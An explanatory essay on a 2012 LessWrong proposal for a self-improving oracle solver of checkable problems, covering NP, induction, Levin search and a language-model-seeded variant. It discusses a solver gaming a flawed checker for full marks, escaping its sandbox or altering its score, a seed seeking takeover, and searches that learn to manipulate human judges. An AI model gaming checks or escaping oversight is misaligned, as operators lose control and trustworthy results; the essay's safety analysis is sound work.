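# Could a Self-Improving Solver of NP-Like Problems Become a General Intelligence and Escape Its Purpose?

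## The proposal: a solver that rewrites itself and is scored on checkable problems

A self-improving solver is a computer program that searches for answers to problems people give it, such as timetables, circuit layouts or mathematical proofs, and for better versions of its own code. Some writers on artificial intelligence have hoped that such a program could become very capable without becoming dangerous. They reason that a program scored only on its answers to well-defined questions has no reason to do anything else.

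*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012), by the user jacobt, is an unusually complete statement of this hope. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk, on 26 February 2012, according to the index of posts in the site's *Oracle AI*. It expands a shorter version that jacobt had posted earlier. The post was never influential (the same index shows a net vote of 4 points), but it prints code for nearly every part of the design, so a reader can work out what the program would do.

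Whether a solver like this could become a general intelligence is a separate question from whether it could escape its purpose. The first question is about ability. Training on one set of problems sometimes improves performance on tasks outside the set, which is called transfer. Enough transfer would amount to general capability, meaning competence on tasks unlike the training problems, including tasks that no program can check efficiently. The second question is about conduct. Here, escape means acting outside the permitted task or outside the computing environment that the solver's operators set up for it. A program might become good at law and medicine by practising on timetables and still only return answers. Escape is also possible without general ability, since a flaw in the software that runs a solver might let it alter the record of its own score even if it is good only at timetables.

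### Cheap to check, costly to find

The whole design rests on a gap between finding an answer and checking one. jacobt illustrates it with a problem known as subset sum: given a list of whole numbers, find some of them, at least one, that add up to exactly zero. His list is 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9. Three additions are enough to confirm that 4, 5, −3 and −6 will do. A program that performs this kind of test, quickly and without judgement, is a checker. Programmers count positions in a list from zero, so the checker expects this answer in the form 0, 1, 2, 4. (The post prints 0, 1, 3, 4, which picks out −5 in place of −3 and sums to −2. Its own checker would have rejected that.)

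Six numbers have 63 non-empty subsets. A computer can try them all in an instant and find the four that work. Sixty numbers have about 10^18 subsets, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need more than 36 years to finish, though checking any one proposed answer would still take at most 59 additions. A faster method splits the sixty numbers into two halves, lists the sums each half can make and looks for a matching pair, which takes a few billion steps. But if the numbers can be very large, every known method still takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the list in the worst case.

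Subset sum belongs to a class of problems called NP, short for nondeterministic polynomial time. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every case whose answer is "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, meaning that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For subset sum, the proof is the subset itself. The definition doesn't require short proofs for cases whose answer is "no", and nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a long list has no subset summing to zero.

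A problem is NP-hard if fast programs can translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Subset sum is both in NP and NP-hard. No one has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists; this is the P versus NP question. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases. Many individual lists are easy, and a solver can be very useful even if it never solves the hard ones.

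In most practical problems, the goal is to find the best answer, not just an acceptable one. In the optimization version of subset sum, the goal is to find the non-empty subset whose sum is nearest to zero. A checker can no longer quickly certify that an answer is right, because it would have to rule out every better subset, but it can still measure how good the answer is. For example, a checker that returned 1/(1 + |sum|) would give a perfect subset a score of 1 and the misprinted one a third. jacobt's loose term "NP-like" covers both kinds of problem. Their answers can be tested or graded quickly but may take very long to find.

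### Where the idea of a seed comes from

The self-rewriting half of the proposal has a longer history. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965 (Yampolskiy's 2015 paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* gives the year as 1966). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI that starts such a process is called a seed AI, a name that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose *General Intelligence and Seed AI* dates from 2001. A seed AI may be weak at first, but it can begin to improve itself by rewriting its own source code, without further human design.

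Yampolskiy distinguishes recursive self-improvement from two weaker kinds. Self-modifying code changes only its form, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Ordinary self-improving software gets better at its task, typically by tuning its parameters against a fixed measure, but the largest gains come early and returns soon diminish. A recursively self-improving program must also get better at improving itself, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

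jacobt was after the recursive kind. In his design the program that solves the training problems is also the program that looks for its own replacement, so a general gain in its ability to search ought to help with both.

### The 2012 design, part by part

The design has four parts: a set of training problems, a solver, a scorer and an improvement loop. Only the solver changes from what the programmers wrote.

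Each training problem consists of a checker and what jacobt calls a steps penalty rate. The checker takes a proposed answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. The steps penalty rate sets how much each step of computation lowers the score. He wanted the training set to cover a wide range of the problems that people would later want solved.

The solver, which jacobt calls an "optimizer", receives the whole problem, including the checker's source code, and returns an answer as a string of text. It could in principle read the checker's code to work out what sort of answer would pass. Human programmers write the first version. jacobt describes only a toy version, which recognises a subset-sum problem from the checker's code and then tries every subset. It would do very well on short lists and fail at everything else. He leaves the real first version unspecified because, he says, writing it is as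 hard as writing any seed AI.

A special interpreter runs the solver in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment inside the computer), counts its steps and cuts it off at a limit. The score on one problem is then

problem score = max(0, answer quality − rate × steps used)

and the limit is one divided by the rate, the point at which the cost of the steps would have swallowed a perfect mark. With a rate of 10^−6, a solver may use up to a million steps, and a right answer after 250,000 of them scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Speed can therefore beat quality. On a problem with graded answers, one of quality 0.8 that took 10,000 steps scores 0.79, more than the perfect answer that took 250,000.

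The score can also favour a solver that exploits a flaw in a checker. The post's example subset-sum checker adds up the numbers at the positions listed in the answer, but never tests whether a position appears twice. The answer 2, 2, 2, 5 gets full marks because it takes −3 three times and 9 once, which sums to zero. A similar trick works on any list that contains a positive and a negative number. For example, 4 taken three times and −3 taken four times sum to zero. On long lists of small numbers, this trick takes far fewer steps than searching for a valid subset, so the design would rank a solver that used it above one that did the task.

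To rate a solver as a whole, the scorer runs it on every training problem and computes

solver score = max(0, (sum of problem scores − 0.1 × compressed length) / number of problems)

where the compressed length is the size of the solver's source code after a standard compression program has squeezed it. The length penalty is there to prevent overfitting, which means doing well on the training problems in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Without it, as jacobt points out, the best solver would be a table of the best answers that people already know. With it, he expects something like Occam's razor to apply: a short program that does well on many different problems has probably found methods that work in general.

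How well this works depends on the constant 0.1, and jacobt says that he does not know the right value. He also leaves the unit unclear, because he refers to bits in his summary, but his code uses the length of the compressed program, which in Python would ordinarily be in bytes. The answer to a sixty-number subset-sum problem is sixty yes-or-no choices, which take up 60 bits, or about 8 bytes. If length is measured in bytes, storing the answer inside the solver lowers the score by 0.8 and can raise it by almost 1, so memorising improves the score (ignoring the few lines of code that look the answer up). If it is measured in bits, the penalty is 6, far more than the solver can gain. jacobt sensibly suggests trial runs with withheld problems to find a good balance, so the printed formula is closer to a sketch than to a finished safeguard against overfitting.

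The improvement loop ties the parts together by treating "write a better solver" as one more problem with a cheap checker, namely the scorer. One pass goes like this:

1. The loop hands the current solver the scorer's source code as a problem, with a budget that starts at a million steps.
2. The solver returns the text of a program, its proposed replacement, or runs out of time.
3. The scorer rates the replacement on all the training problems. If its score is strictly higher than the current solver's, it becomes the current solver, and the budget goes back to a million steps.
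4. Otherwise the old solver stays, the budget doubles, and the loop begins again.

After ten failures in a row, the budget is about a billion steps, and after twenty it is about a trillion. People can also submit improvements, which must pass the same test.

The solver may not have enough computation to score its own candidates. Suppose there are a thousand training problems, each with a limit of a million steps. Rating one slow candidate can then take a billion steps, but the solver starts its search for a replacement with only a million. It therefore cannot test its ideas by running the full scorer on them. It has to rely on signs that a change will help that take fewer steps to check, and the design does not specify what those signs are. The solver, as written, also never sees its own source code, so it must derive each replacement from the scorer alone. jacobt notes that a practical version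 might build on the current solver instead, though he knew of no good theory for scoring such incremental changes.

### What the author claimed

jacobt made two claims for the design, and both came with conditions. The first concerns ability. He lists uses that range from writing software that provably meets a specification, through mathematical proof and protein folding, to finding general patterns in data, and he says that a solver which did well on all of them "deserves to be called an oracle AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. An oracle, in a usage that LessWrong traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent system that only answers questions and has no means of acting in the world. The step from training problems to new problems rests on the Occam's razor argument. The step to very high ability rests on the loop: a solver that is good at many kinds of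 problem should also be good at the problem of improving itself, and each improvement should make the next one easier to find.

The second claim is that the design is safe. jacobt's main reason is that the loop judges each version only on its present results, never on what its successors achieve. As a further precaution, he would disconnect the machine from the internet while the solver runs. He says at the top of the post that he sees no catastrophic flaw but that one may exist. He claims only that the solver itself would not turn against its operators, and he thinks the largest danger is that people might ask a powerful solver to design weapons.

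In the discussion below the post, one commenter asked what would happen if the first solver, or seed, were already an intelligent system with its own goals, such as a crude simulation of a human brain that knew how the experiment worked and wanted to take over the world. jacobt replied that he would advise against a seed with drives related to the outside world, and that he saw no need for one, because most machine-learning programs have no such drives. The commenter answered that most machine-learning programs could not power this kind of self-improvement either. The safety claim therefore also depended on having a seed that lacked such drives but could still power the self-improvement, and nobody at the time knew how to write one.

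### The same design with a language model as its seed

Programmers now have a candidate for the missing part. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and current models write and revise computer code. The natural test of the 2012 proposal is therefore the same design with a language model as its first solver. Its training problems come from three families:

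- satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true;
- scheduling, which asks for the best way to fit jobs to machines, rooms or hours;
- proof search, which asks for a proof of a given mathematical statement, in a formal language that a computer can verify line by line.

All three have cheap checkers, and between them they cover plain yes-or-no tests and graded answers.

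The old code needs some adjustment, most clearly to its length penalty. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, fill ten gigabytes after compression. At 0.1 per byte, the penalty is a billion points. Since no problem is worth more than one point, the model would need over a billion training problems to score above zero. With fewer, the loop would replace the model with the first short script that scored above zero. The test case instead penalizes only the length that a new version adds to the seed. This is close to jacobt's own summary of the rule, which accepts an improvement if it does not make the program significantly more complex. The solver can also see its current code, an extension he thought might be needed in practice, and a new version may change the model's weights, the code around them, or both.

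The change of seed matters more than any of these repairs. jacobt pictured a program that people had written only for the training problems. A language model already contains a great deal of information about the world outside those problems, including how computers work, how people behave and how programmers test software. That makes it a far stronger starting point than anything available in 2012, but it also makes it doubtful that the model is the kind of seed his safety claim assumed.

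A verdict on the test case depends on both the solver's ability and its conduct. The questions about ability are what a solver of checkable problems could be asked to do, whether one search method can serve many kinds of problem, how far a solver can improve itself before the gains run out, and whether skill at satisfiability, scheduling and proof carries over to tasks that have no checker. The questions about conduct are whether a solver scored only on its answers could come to pursue something beyond them, what trained models have done when they had another way to raise their score, and how much protection isolation, resets and similar restrictions provide.

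## What a solver of checkable problems could be asked to do

Most of the uses jacobt lists fit the format of a checker plus a search, though some fit only after a person has done a lot of preparatory work. The uses are also more alike than they seem from their different subjects, because computer scientists know how to translate many checkable problems into one another.

### How one problem can encode another

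Suppose a school has to fit three exams, A, B and C, into a morning and an afternoon. One student takes both A and B, and another takes both B and C, so neither pair can share a slot. To turn this into a satisfiability problem, let a be true if A is in the morning and false if it is in the afternoon, and define b and c the same way. The formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true exactly when A and B are in different slots. Replacing a with c gives the formula for B and C. Making a and c true and b false satisfies both formulas, which puts A and C in the morning and B in the afternoon. If a third student took both A and C, no assignment would satisfy all the clauses, and no timetable would work.

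A translation of this kind, called a reduction, is a fast procedure that turns any case of one problem into a case of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. His proof encodes the checker as a formula. Some variables stand for the symbols of the proposed answer, and the rest record the state of the computer at each step of the checker's run. The clauses require each step to follow correctly from the one before and the run to end in acceptance. Some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula if and only if some answer passes the checker. The formula's length grows only polynomially with the checker's running time.

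A problem is NP-complete if, like subset sum, it is both in NP and NP-hard. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology, industry and logic are NP-complete.

A solver of yes-or-no questions can also find best answers. To find the length of the shortest tour of a list of cities, one can ask whether a tour under 1,000 kilometres exists, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Twenty questions are enough to find the right length among a million possibilities.

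### Proofs, programs and designs

Proof search is the clearest example on jacobt's list. A program can quickly verify a formal proof, so a solver could be asked whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Kurt Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. Trying every string of n binary symbols takes 2^n attempts, which is infeasible for n = 1,000, but Gödel saw no obvious reason why a much faster method could not exist. He wrote that such a method would let a mathematician set n so high that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question further. Machines could then do the work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

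The limit on length matters because no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, as a participant pointed out in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a LessWrong discussion of uses for a fast solver of an NP-complete problem. This did not trouble him much, since he had no interest in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis longer than 10,000 pages. Another participant replied that a statement with only very long proofs in one formal system may have a short proof in a slightly stronger one. Mathematicians do sometimes adopt new axioms, but nobody has a checker for whether an axiom is a good one.

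Software is harder to turn into a checkable problem, because testing a program on every possible input is infeasible even for 100-bit inputs, of which there are about 10^30. jacobt proposes asking for what he calls self-proving code, a program together with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The checker then needs to verify only the proof, and the solver's task is to search for a program and its proof together.

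For inventions, the checker is a simulation. An engineer who wants a light bracket that will carry a certain load can write a program that takes a proposed shape, computes the stresses and returns a score. jacobt adds that people must already have a model of physics to test the invention against. Protein folding can be handled the same way. Given a formula for a molecule's energy, the solver searches for the shape with the lowest energy. Whether the real protein takes that shape depends on how accurate the formula is, which the solver cannot test.

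### Induction as a search for short programs

The item with the widest consequences is induction, that is, working out a general pattern from past observations and using it to predict new ones. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* treats it as one more optimization problem: find the model that maximizes P(model) × P(data | model), with a limit on the model's running time. The first factor is the model's probability before anyone has seen the data, and the second is the probability that the model gives to the data. jacobt doesn't define P(model). The usual choice is 2^−L for a program L bits long, so each extra bit halves it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

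total cost in bits = program length − log₂ P(data | model)

The best model is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a sensor records a 0 or a 1 every hour. Its 200 readings alternate, except for four errors. Four candidate models, with invented but plausible program lengths, compare as follows.

| Model | Program length (bits) | Cost of the data (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading is a coin toss | 10 | 200 | 210 |
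| Readings alternate without exception | 25 | infinite | infinite |
| Readings alternate, with 2% errors | 40 | 28.3 | 68.3 |
| A stored copy of the 200 readings | 215 | 0 | 215 |

The 28.3 bits come from four wrong predictions at 5.64 bits each and 196 correct ones at 0.029 bits each. Strict alternation gives the actual data a probability of zero, since a single reading that breaks the pattern rules it out. The stored copy fits the data perfectly, but it makes no prediction for reading 201 and is penalized for its length. The third model is easily the best, and it predicts the next reading with 98% confidence.

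A checker can compute these totals by running each program, so induction fits the format. But jacobt's criterion, taken literally, would give every model on this problem a score of zero, because the winning product is 2^−68.3, or about 3 × 10^−21, and the penalty in his example is 10^−6 for each step of computation. A usable checker could instead return the share of bits saved, which is 1 − 68.3/200, or about 0.66.

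The model must also print its probability for each next reading. If it is a simulator that makes random choices as it runs, the probability of the data is a sum over all the choices it might have made. With a hundred random bits there are 2^100 combinations, and nobody knows a fast general way to add up their probabilities. The time limit is also necessary, because no checker can tell in general whether a running program will ever stop.

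Real data may not have a short description. In the 3-SAT discussion, one participant gave the example of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and a hundred more Fibonacci numbers, where the smallest circuit that outputs the list would be the rule that generates it. Another doubted that the smallest circuit for stock prices, a genome or the works of Shakespeare would reveal much. The reply was that the shortest description must use whatever regularity the data has, and that the same regularity can be used for prediction. That seems right, but we still don't know how much regularity there is to find. Regularity may also disappear when people exploit it. If several traders had such a solver, prices would probably stop following their past patterns.

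There is a mathematical reason to expect a short program that fits past data to predict well. Aaronson presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant for the simple case in which each example has a yes-or-no label and some program in a known set gives every label correctly. If the set contains |H| programs, then

m = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every program in the set that fits all of them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases. The proof is short. A program with an error rate above ε passes m independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, and multiplying by |H| bounds the chance that any bad program passes them all. For programs of 40 bits, with ε and δ both at 1%, about 3,200 examples will do. For 80 bits, the number is about 6,000.

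Aaronson points out that the theorem gives no method for finding a program that fits, and that for some natural learning problems, such as inferring the rules of a grammar from examples, a fast method would also break widely used encryption. He considers the theorem's most serious drawback to be its assumption that future cases come from the same source as past ones. A solver that excelled at this kind of induction would predict such cases very well, like a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions. The theorem doesn't cover the kind of learning that let Einstein predict phenomena unlike any yet observed, and Aaronson calls a mathematical account of it an outstanding open problem.

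### What universal prediction would require

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious form of induction in 1964. His method weights each possible next symbol by 2^−K, where K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence so far followed by that symbol. If some program of s bits generates the sequence, the method predicts well at most positions once the sequence is much longer than s. But no program can compute K for every sequence, so nobody can run the method.

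*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), a report of the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), proves an efficient counterpart, assuming that a fast program can estimate how far any string will compress. More precisely, K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t steps. The assumption is that a randomized algorithm, running in time polynomial in t and the length n of x, can output with high probability a number that is at least K(x) and at most K^t(x) plus a constant multiple of log n.

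Given that, they construct a predictor that works on every source of the following kind. An unknown randomized program, s bits long, produces m strings within t steps. If m is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), then at a randomly chosen position, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's probabilities for the next string are within ε of the true ones. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

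Their method divides the sequence into blocks. To predict the next string, it lets candidate programs consult the earlier blocks but extends only the current one. Earlier methods failed on sequences with a short description that takes an enormous amount of computation to exploit, because the methods' running time grew exponentially with the size of this hidden part. When each block can draw on all the earlier ones, the hidden part is spread thinly over many blocks, and the running time per block stays polynomial on average.

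"Efficient" is used here in its theoretical sense, which allows impractically long running times. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem requires a million strings, multiplied by an unstated constant. The bound on running time is a polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), so with δ = 0.1 it contains t^10. If t is a million, t^10 is 10^60.

The assumption holds if NP is easy on average. This means that for every problem in NP, and every way a fast program can generate cases of it, a fast randomized method solves most of the cases and reports failure on the rest, without giving wrong answers. This is weaker than P = NP, since some cases could remain hard. Most complexity theorists still expect the assumption to be false, because it would let someone reverse the one-way functions on which cryptography depends. The theorem therefore supports jacobt's view that induction belongs with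 the other NP-like problems, and makes it precise, but provides no evidence that his loop would produce a powerful enough solver.

### A perfect solver and a good one

If P = NP, and the method were fast in practice as well as in theory, a computer could find any proof of reasonable length. Aaronson thinks there is an excellent chance that it could settle the six other problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced million-dollar prizes alongside P versus NP. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) adds cracked encryption, better drug design and optimal routes. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has long made the same argument about learning as the proposal does, that one could simply find the smallest program consistent with the data, which would make tasks such as translation and weather forecasting far easier.

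Nobody has such a method, but people already enjoy some of its benefits. Fortnow named this situation "Optiland" in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), a post on the Computational Complexity blog announcing a January 2022 article. In Optiland, computers solve many of the hardest NP-complete problems in practice while cryptography stays secure. A team of mathematicians has computed the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. Satisfiability programs routinely handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables. Yet factoring the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes remains out of reach, even though a computer can check the answer in a split second.

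Programs like these rely on heuristics, methods that work on many cases but are not guaranteed to work on all. A good heuristic carries over to other problems less reliably than a perfect solver does. For example, one can write a factoring problem as a satisfiability formula, and a perfect satisfiability solver would then find the factors. A heuristic that works well on timetables may fail on that formula, because the formula lacks the regularities the heuristic relied on.

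We also learn less when a heuristic fails than when a perfect solver does. If a perfect solver finds no proof under 10,000 pages, then none exists, which is the inference Gödel had in mind, whereas a heuristic may have missed one. Similarly, in induction, a heuristic may return a 90-bit model when a 40-bit model would have predicted better, and we couldn't tell from its output.

John D. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A bad proof wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Anything the 2012 loop produced would be an unreliable heuristic with checkable answers, so its value would depend on which problems it happened to be good at.

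### Asking for a model, then for a plan

One commenter on the 2012 proposal argued that a strong solver of checkable problems was already close to being a system that acts in the world, because a user could ask it first for a good approximate model of its observations and then for a plan that achieves some goal according to that model. A participant in the 3-SAT discussion made the same argument and called the two steps "efficient learning" and "efficient planning".

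Suppose a caretaker wants to heat a building cheaply. In the first problem, the solver is given three months of hourly records of outdoor temperature, boiler setting and room temperature, and looks for a short program that predicts the room temperature from the other two. In the second, it is given that program and tomorrow's weather forecast, and looks for a list of 24 boiler settings, one for each hour. The checker runs the program on the list and returns zero if the predicted room temperature falls below 19°C in any hour, and otherwise a score that rises as fuel use falls. With ten possible settings per hour there are 10^24 lists, but checking one takes a moment. Solving both problems is enough to run the boiler, although neither is stated in terms of intelligence or action.

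The weak point is the model. If the boiler never ran above setting 6 during those three months, the model's predictions for setting 9 are guesses. A search over plans will choose setting 9 whenever the guess is too favourable, so it tends to choose plans the model is wrong about. Valiant's theorem requires future cases to come from the same source as past ones, and here they no longer do. Hirahara and Nanashima extend their result to choosing actions with nearly the lowest expected loss, but in their setting the data arrive regardless of what the decision-maker does. Planning is harder because each action changes what happens next. The caretaker could reduce the problem by trying some unusual settings, recording the results and asking for a new model.

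In the 3-SAT discussion, a sceptic repeatedly asked how anyone would specify the outcome. The answer was that the person posing the problem supplies a property of the outcome that a program can test. In the example, the caretaker supplies the 19°C and the wish to save fuel, and decides what to record and which controls the plan may change. The solver contributes no goal, so the arrangement is a person using a tool, at least while the caretaker reads the plan and sets the boiler by hand.

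A short script could do those jobs instead. It would send the records to the solver, send the resulting model back to the solver with the goal, apply the first setting, add the new reading to the records and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal in a changing environment without any change to the solver. The 2012 commenter expected that removing people from the loop would make the system radically more effective, which would give its owners a reason to do it.

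In an older LessWrong discussion, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, one participant argued that a box which only predicts the next bit of a sequence would not try to manipulate its operator, whereas AIXI would. AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts equally well, using Solomonoff's method, but also searches for the actions that bring the most reward. A strong enough solver could do both the prediction and the planning, so it would be general even if its goal always came from outside.

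### Questions with no cheap checker

Some well-defined questions fall outside the format for mathematical reasons. A puzzle needs only one good answer, but a proof that White can force a win at chess must give White a first move and then a good response to every reply Black could make, until the game ends. With 30 possible replies per turn and 40 turns, a full proof would have about 10^59 branches. If P = NP, problems with any fixed number of alternations between White's choices and Black's replies would become manageable, but chess sets no fixed number in advance. For chess on boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method for perfect play exists, so even P = NP would not supply one.

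A checker can measure a chess program's strength by having it play an opponent and counting its wins. This check is easy to run, but it measures only relative strength, not whether the play is perfect. Programs trained by playing against themselves have long beaten every human player. People often make a question checkable by replacing it with a similar one that a program can score.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in July 2025, makes checkability close to the whole story. Wei, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions:

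- people agree on what counts as a good answer;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result closely tracks the quality of the answer;
- the score ranks answers by degree instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes candidate solutions and scores them. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Wei expects every solvable problem that meets all five conditions to be solved within a few years. He points out that such a system need not generalize, since a single answer to an open problem may be valuable in itself.

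Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have built. But he also notes that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions rarely become popular, so the record contains few tasks that could have counted against his law. Published replies have been slight. One reader, whose comment survives in a repost by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, asked about cryptography, where checking an answer takes almost no computation but finding one is still infeasible. Wei's fifth condition partly answers this, because a guess that matches 999 of the 1,000 digits of a prime factor fails the test with no sign that it was close. His law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it hard to refute with an unsolved task. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's essay, uses the law to explain why AI can excel at competition mathematics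 but struggle to translate Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The small amount of written Tlingit explains the difficulty at least as well.

Wei is more persuasive about the law's limits. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but learning whether it improves people's health would take years. Such delays make a large search impractical. A solver that tests a million candidates at one per second finishes in under 12 days, but if each test takes six months and they run one after another, it needs 500,000 years. As Wei says, people can sometimes do the work of checking in advance by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. For the diet, they could build a simulated body using data from past medical trials, but the solver would then be optimizing for results in the simulation rather than for people's health.

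A fast, precise checker can also test for the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is very short. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A commenter on the 2012 post thought that getting the specification right was the main difficulty, because software engineering consists largely of working it out. He also claimed that anyone with an airtight specification of a friendly AI would already have one. jacobt replied that a specification is only a test, and that mathematicians can recognize a formal proof that P ≠ NP without knowing how to find one. He is right about that, but in mathematics the test already exists. For most things that people want from an AI, someone would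 first have to write the test.

jacobt suggested using induction here too: collect pairs of English descriptions and formal specifications, and have the solver find a simple program that turns the first into the second. For friendly AI, he considered collecting human ratings of many designs and then asking for a design with a high predicted rating. He warned that this might produce designs that were good at persuading people. A participant in the 3-SAT discussion had a similar idea, with a simulated human as the checker, who would judge which short phrases were real insights. Another objected that a search for phrases that impress the judge may find ones that manipulate the judge, and that the risk grows as true insights get rarer. The proposed safeguards were a tight limit on length and a team to review the top 100,000 phrases in random order. These might help, but they don't alter what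 the search selects for, which is the judge's approval.

### The test case: three families of problems

The solver that starts from a language model trains only on satisfiability, scheduling and proof search. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, including the search for a short program that fits a set of data. But the reduction guarantees success only for a perfect solver, which this one will not be, and the route is unpromising in practice. If the candidate programs may run for a million steps, the formula that encodes the search will have at least millions of clauses and will look nothing like the formulas in an ordinary training set.

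More simply, the operators could pose an induction problem directly, since the design accepts any checker. The model would answer with a short program, a kind of text it already writes well. Scheduling problems already cover half of the two-query argument, because each is a request for a plan within a model that people wrote by hand. The operators could cover the other half by adding one more family, in which the solver explains recorded data and later data test the explanation. The choice of three narrow-looking families therefore does little to limit what someone could ask of the finished solver, though it may greatly affect how well the solver answers.

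Unlike the 2012 design, the new seed is a language model that can draft a checker from a description in plain English, the translation jacobt hoped to obtain by induction. This makes it much easier to put everyday requests into the format. But the scorer rates answers against whatever checker it receives and cannot test whether that checker matches what the person meant.

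## Whether one search method can cover many kinds of problem

The 2012 design relies on a single solver for every problem people give it. Leonid Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) describes a method that could in principle do this. It works on any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly and requires no insight into the problem, but it is far too slow to use. Later researchers have tried to make it faster while keeping its generality.

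### Levin's universal search

Levin's idea was to search for a program that prints the answer, giving each program a share of the running time that depends on its length. Programs are strings of bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of L bits gets a share of 2^−L, and all the shares together add up to at most 1. In a common modern version, the search runs in rounds:

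1. Start with a small budget of T steps.
2. Run each program of L bits for T/2^L steps, skipping any whose share is less than one step, and pass whatever it prints to the checker.
3. If the checker accepts an answer, stop. Otherwise double T and begin again.

With T = 1,024, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. A program of L bits that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in the first round with a budget of at least 2^L × t. All the rounds up to that point take at most about four times as long, so roughly

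search cost = 2^L × t

for whichever successful program makes this product smallest.

If a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^9 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If the shortest successful program has 100 bits and also runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^33 steps. A machine performing 10^18 steps per second would need 40 million years.

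The multiplier 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If a 100-bit program can solve every timetabling problem, the multiplier is 2^100 whether there are ten exams or ten thousand. Theorists usually ignore constant multipliers, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as any method can be. If P = NP, it already finds an answer to every solvable case of every NP problem in polynomial time.

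Subset sum shows how little this helps in practice. Suppose the faster method, which splits the list in half, takes 500 bits to write down. It needs about 2^(n/2) steps on a list of n numbers, so Levin's search finds the answer this way after about 2^(500 + n/2) steps. But the search also tries programs that just print a subset, and it reaches one that prints the right subset after about 2^n steps. The faster method therefore comes first only on lists of more than 1,000 numbers, where the search takes at least 2^1000 steps either way.

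In the comments on *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, jacobt argued that if a better solver exists, the current one will eventually find it, at least by brute force. His loop doubles the budget after each failure, and under Levin's formula each doubling lets the search reach programs one bit longer. Finding a better solver that was 1,000 bits long would take about a thousand doublings.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* reduced the multiplier to 5, with a method that isn't limited to problems with a fast checker. The method spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time, and it favours the program with the best proven time limit. But the search for proofs adds a fixed delay, which can be astronomically long. Schmidhuber later based his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself, on a similar rule that it must prove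 before it acts.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the cost of universal search could grow polynomially with the program length L instead of exponentially. This is too much to hope for, because it would imply that P equals NP. Any n-bit answer has a program that just prints it, which is little more than n bits long and takes about n steps. A universal search whose cost was polynomial in both L and the running time t would find that program in polynomial time. Making L smaller is a more promising approach.

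### Solomonoff's training sequences

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language has a short name for a routine that would otherwise take many bits to write, every program that uses the routine gets shorter. If reused code leaves only 20 new bits to find instead of 100, the number of programs to try falls by a factor of 2^80, or about 10^24, which turns the 40-million-year search above into the one that takes seconds.

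Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the 1964 theory of universal prediction, built a research programme on this. *LevinSearch79* (Solomonoff, 1979), a set of working notes, describes a plan for a "Thinking Machine" that would try candidate programs in order of their probability divided by their running time. To build its starting language, Solomonoff planned to list many methods that had already proved useful, such as linear regression, break them into common parts and give the most useful parts the shortest codes.

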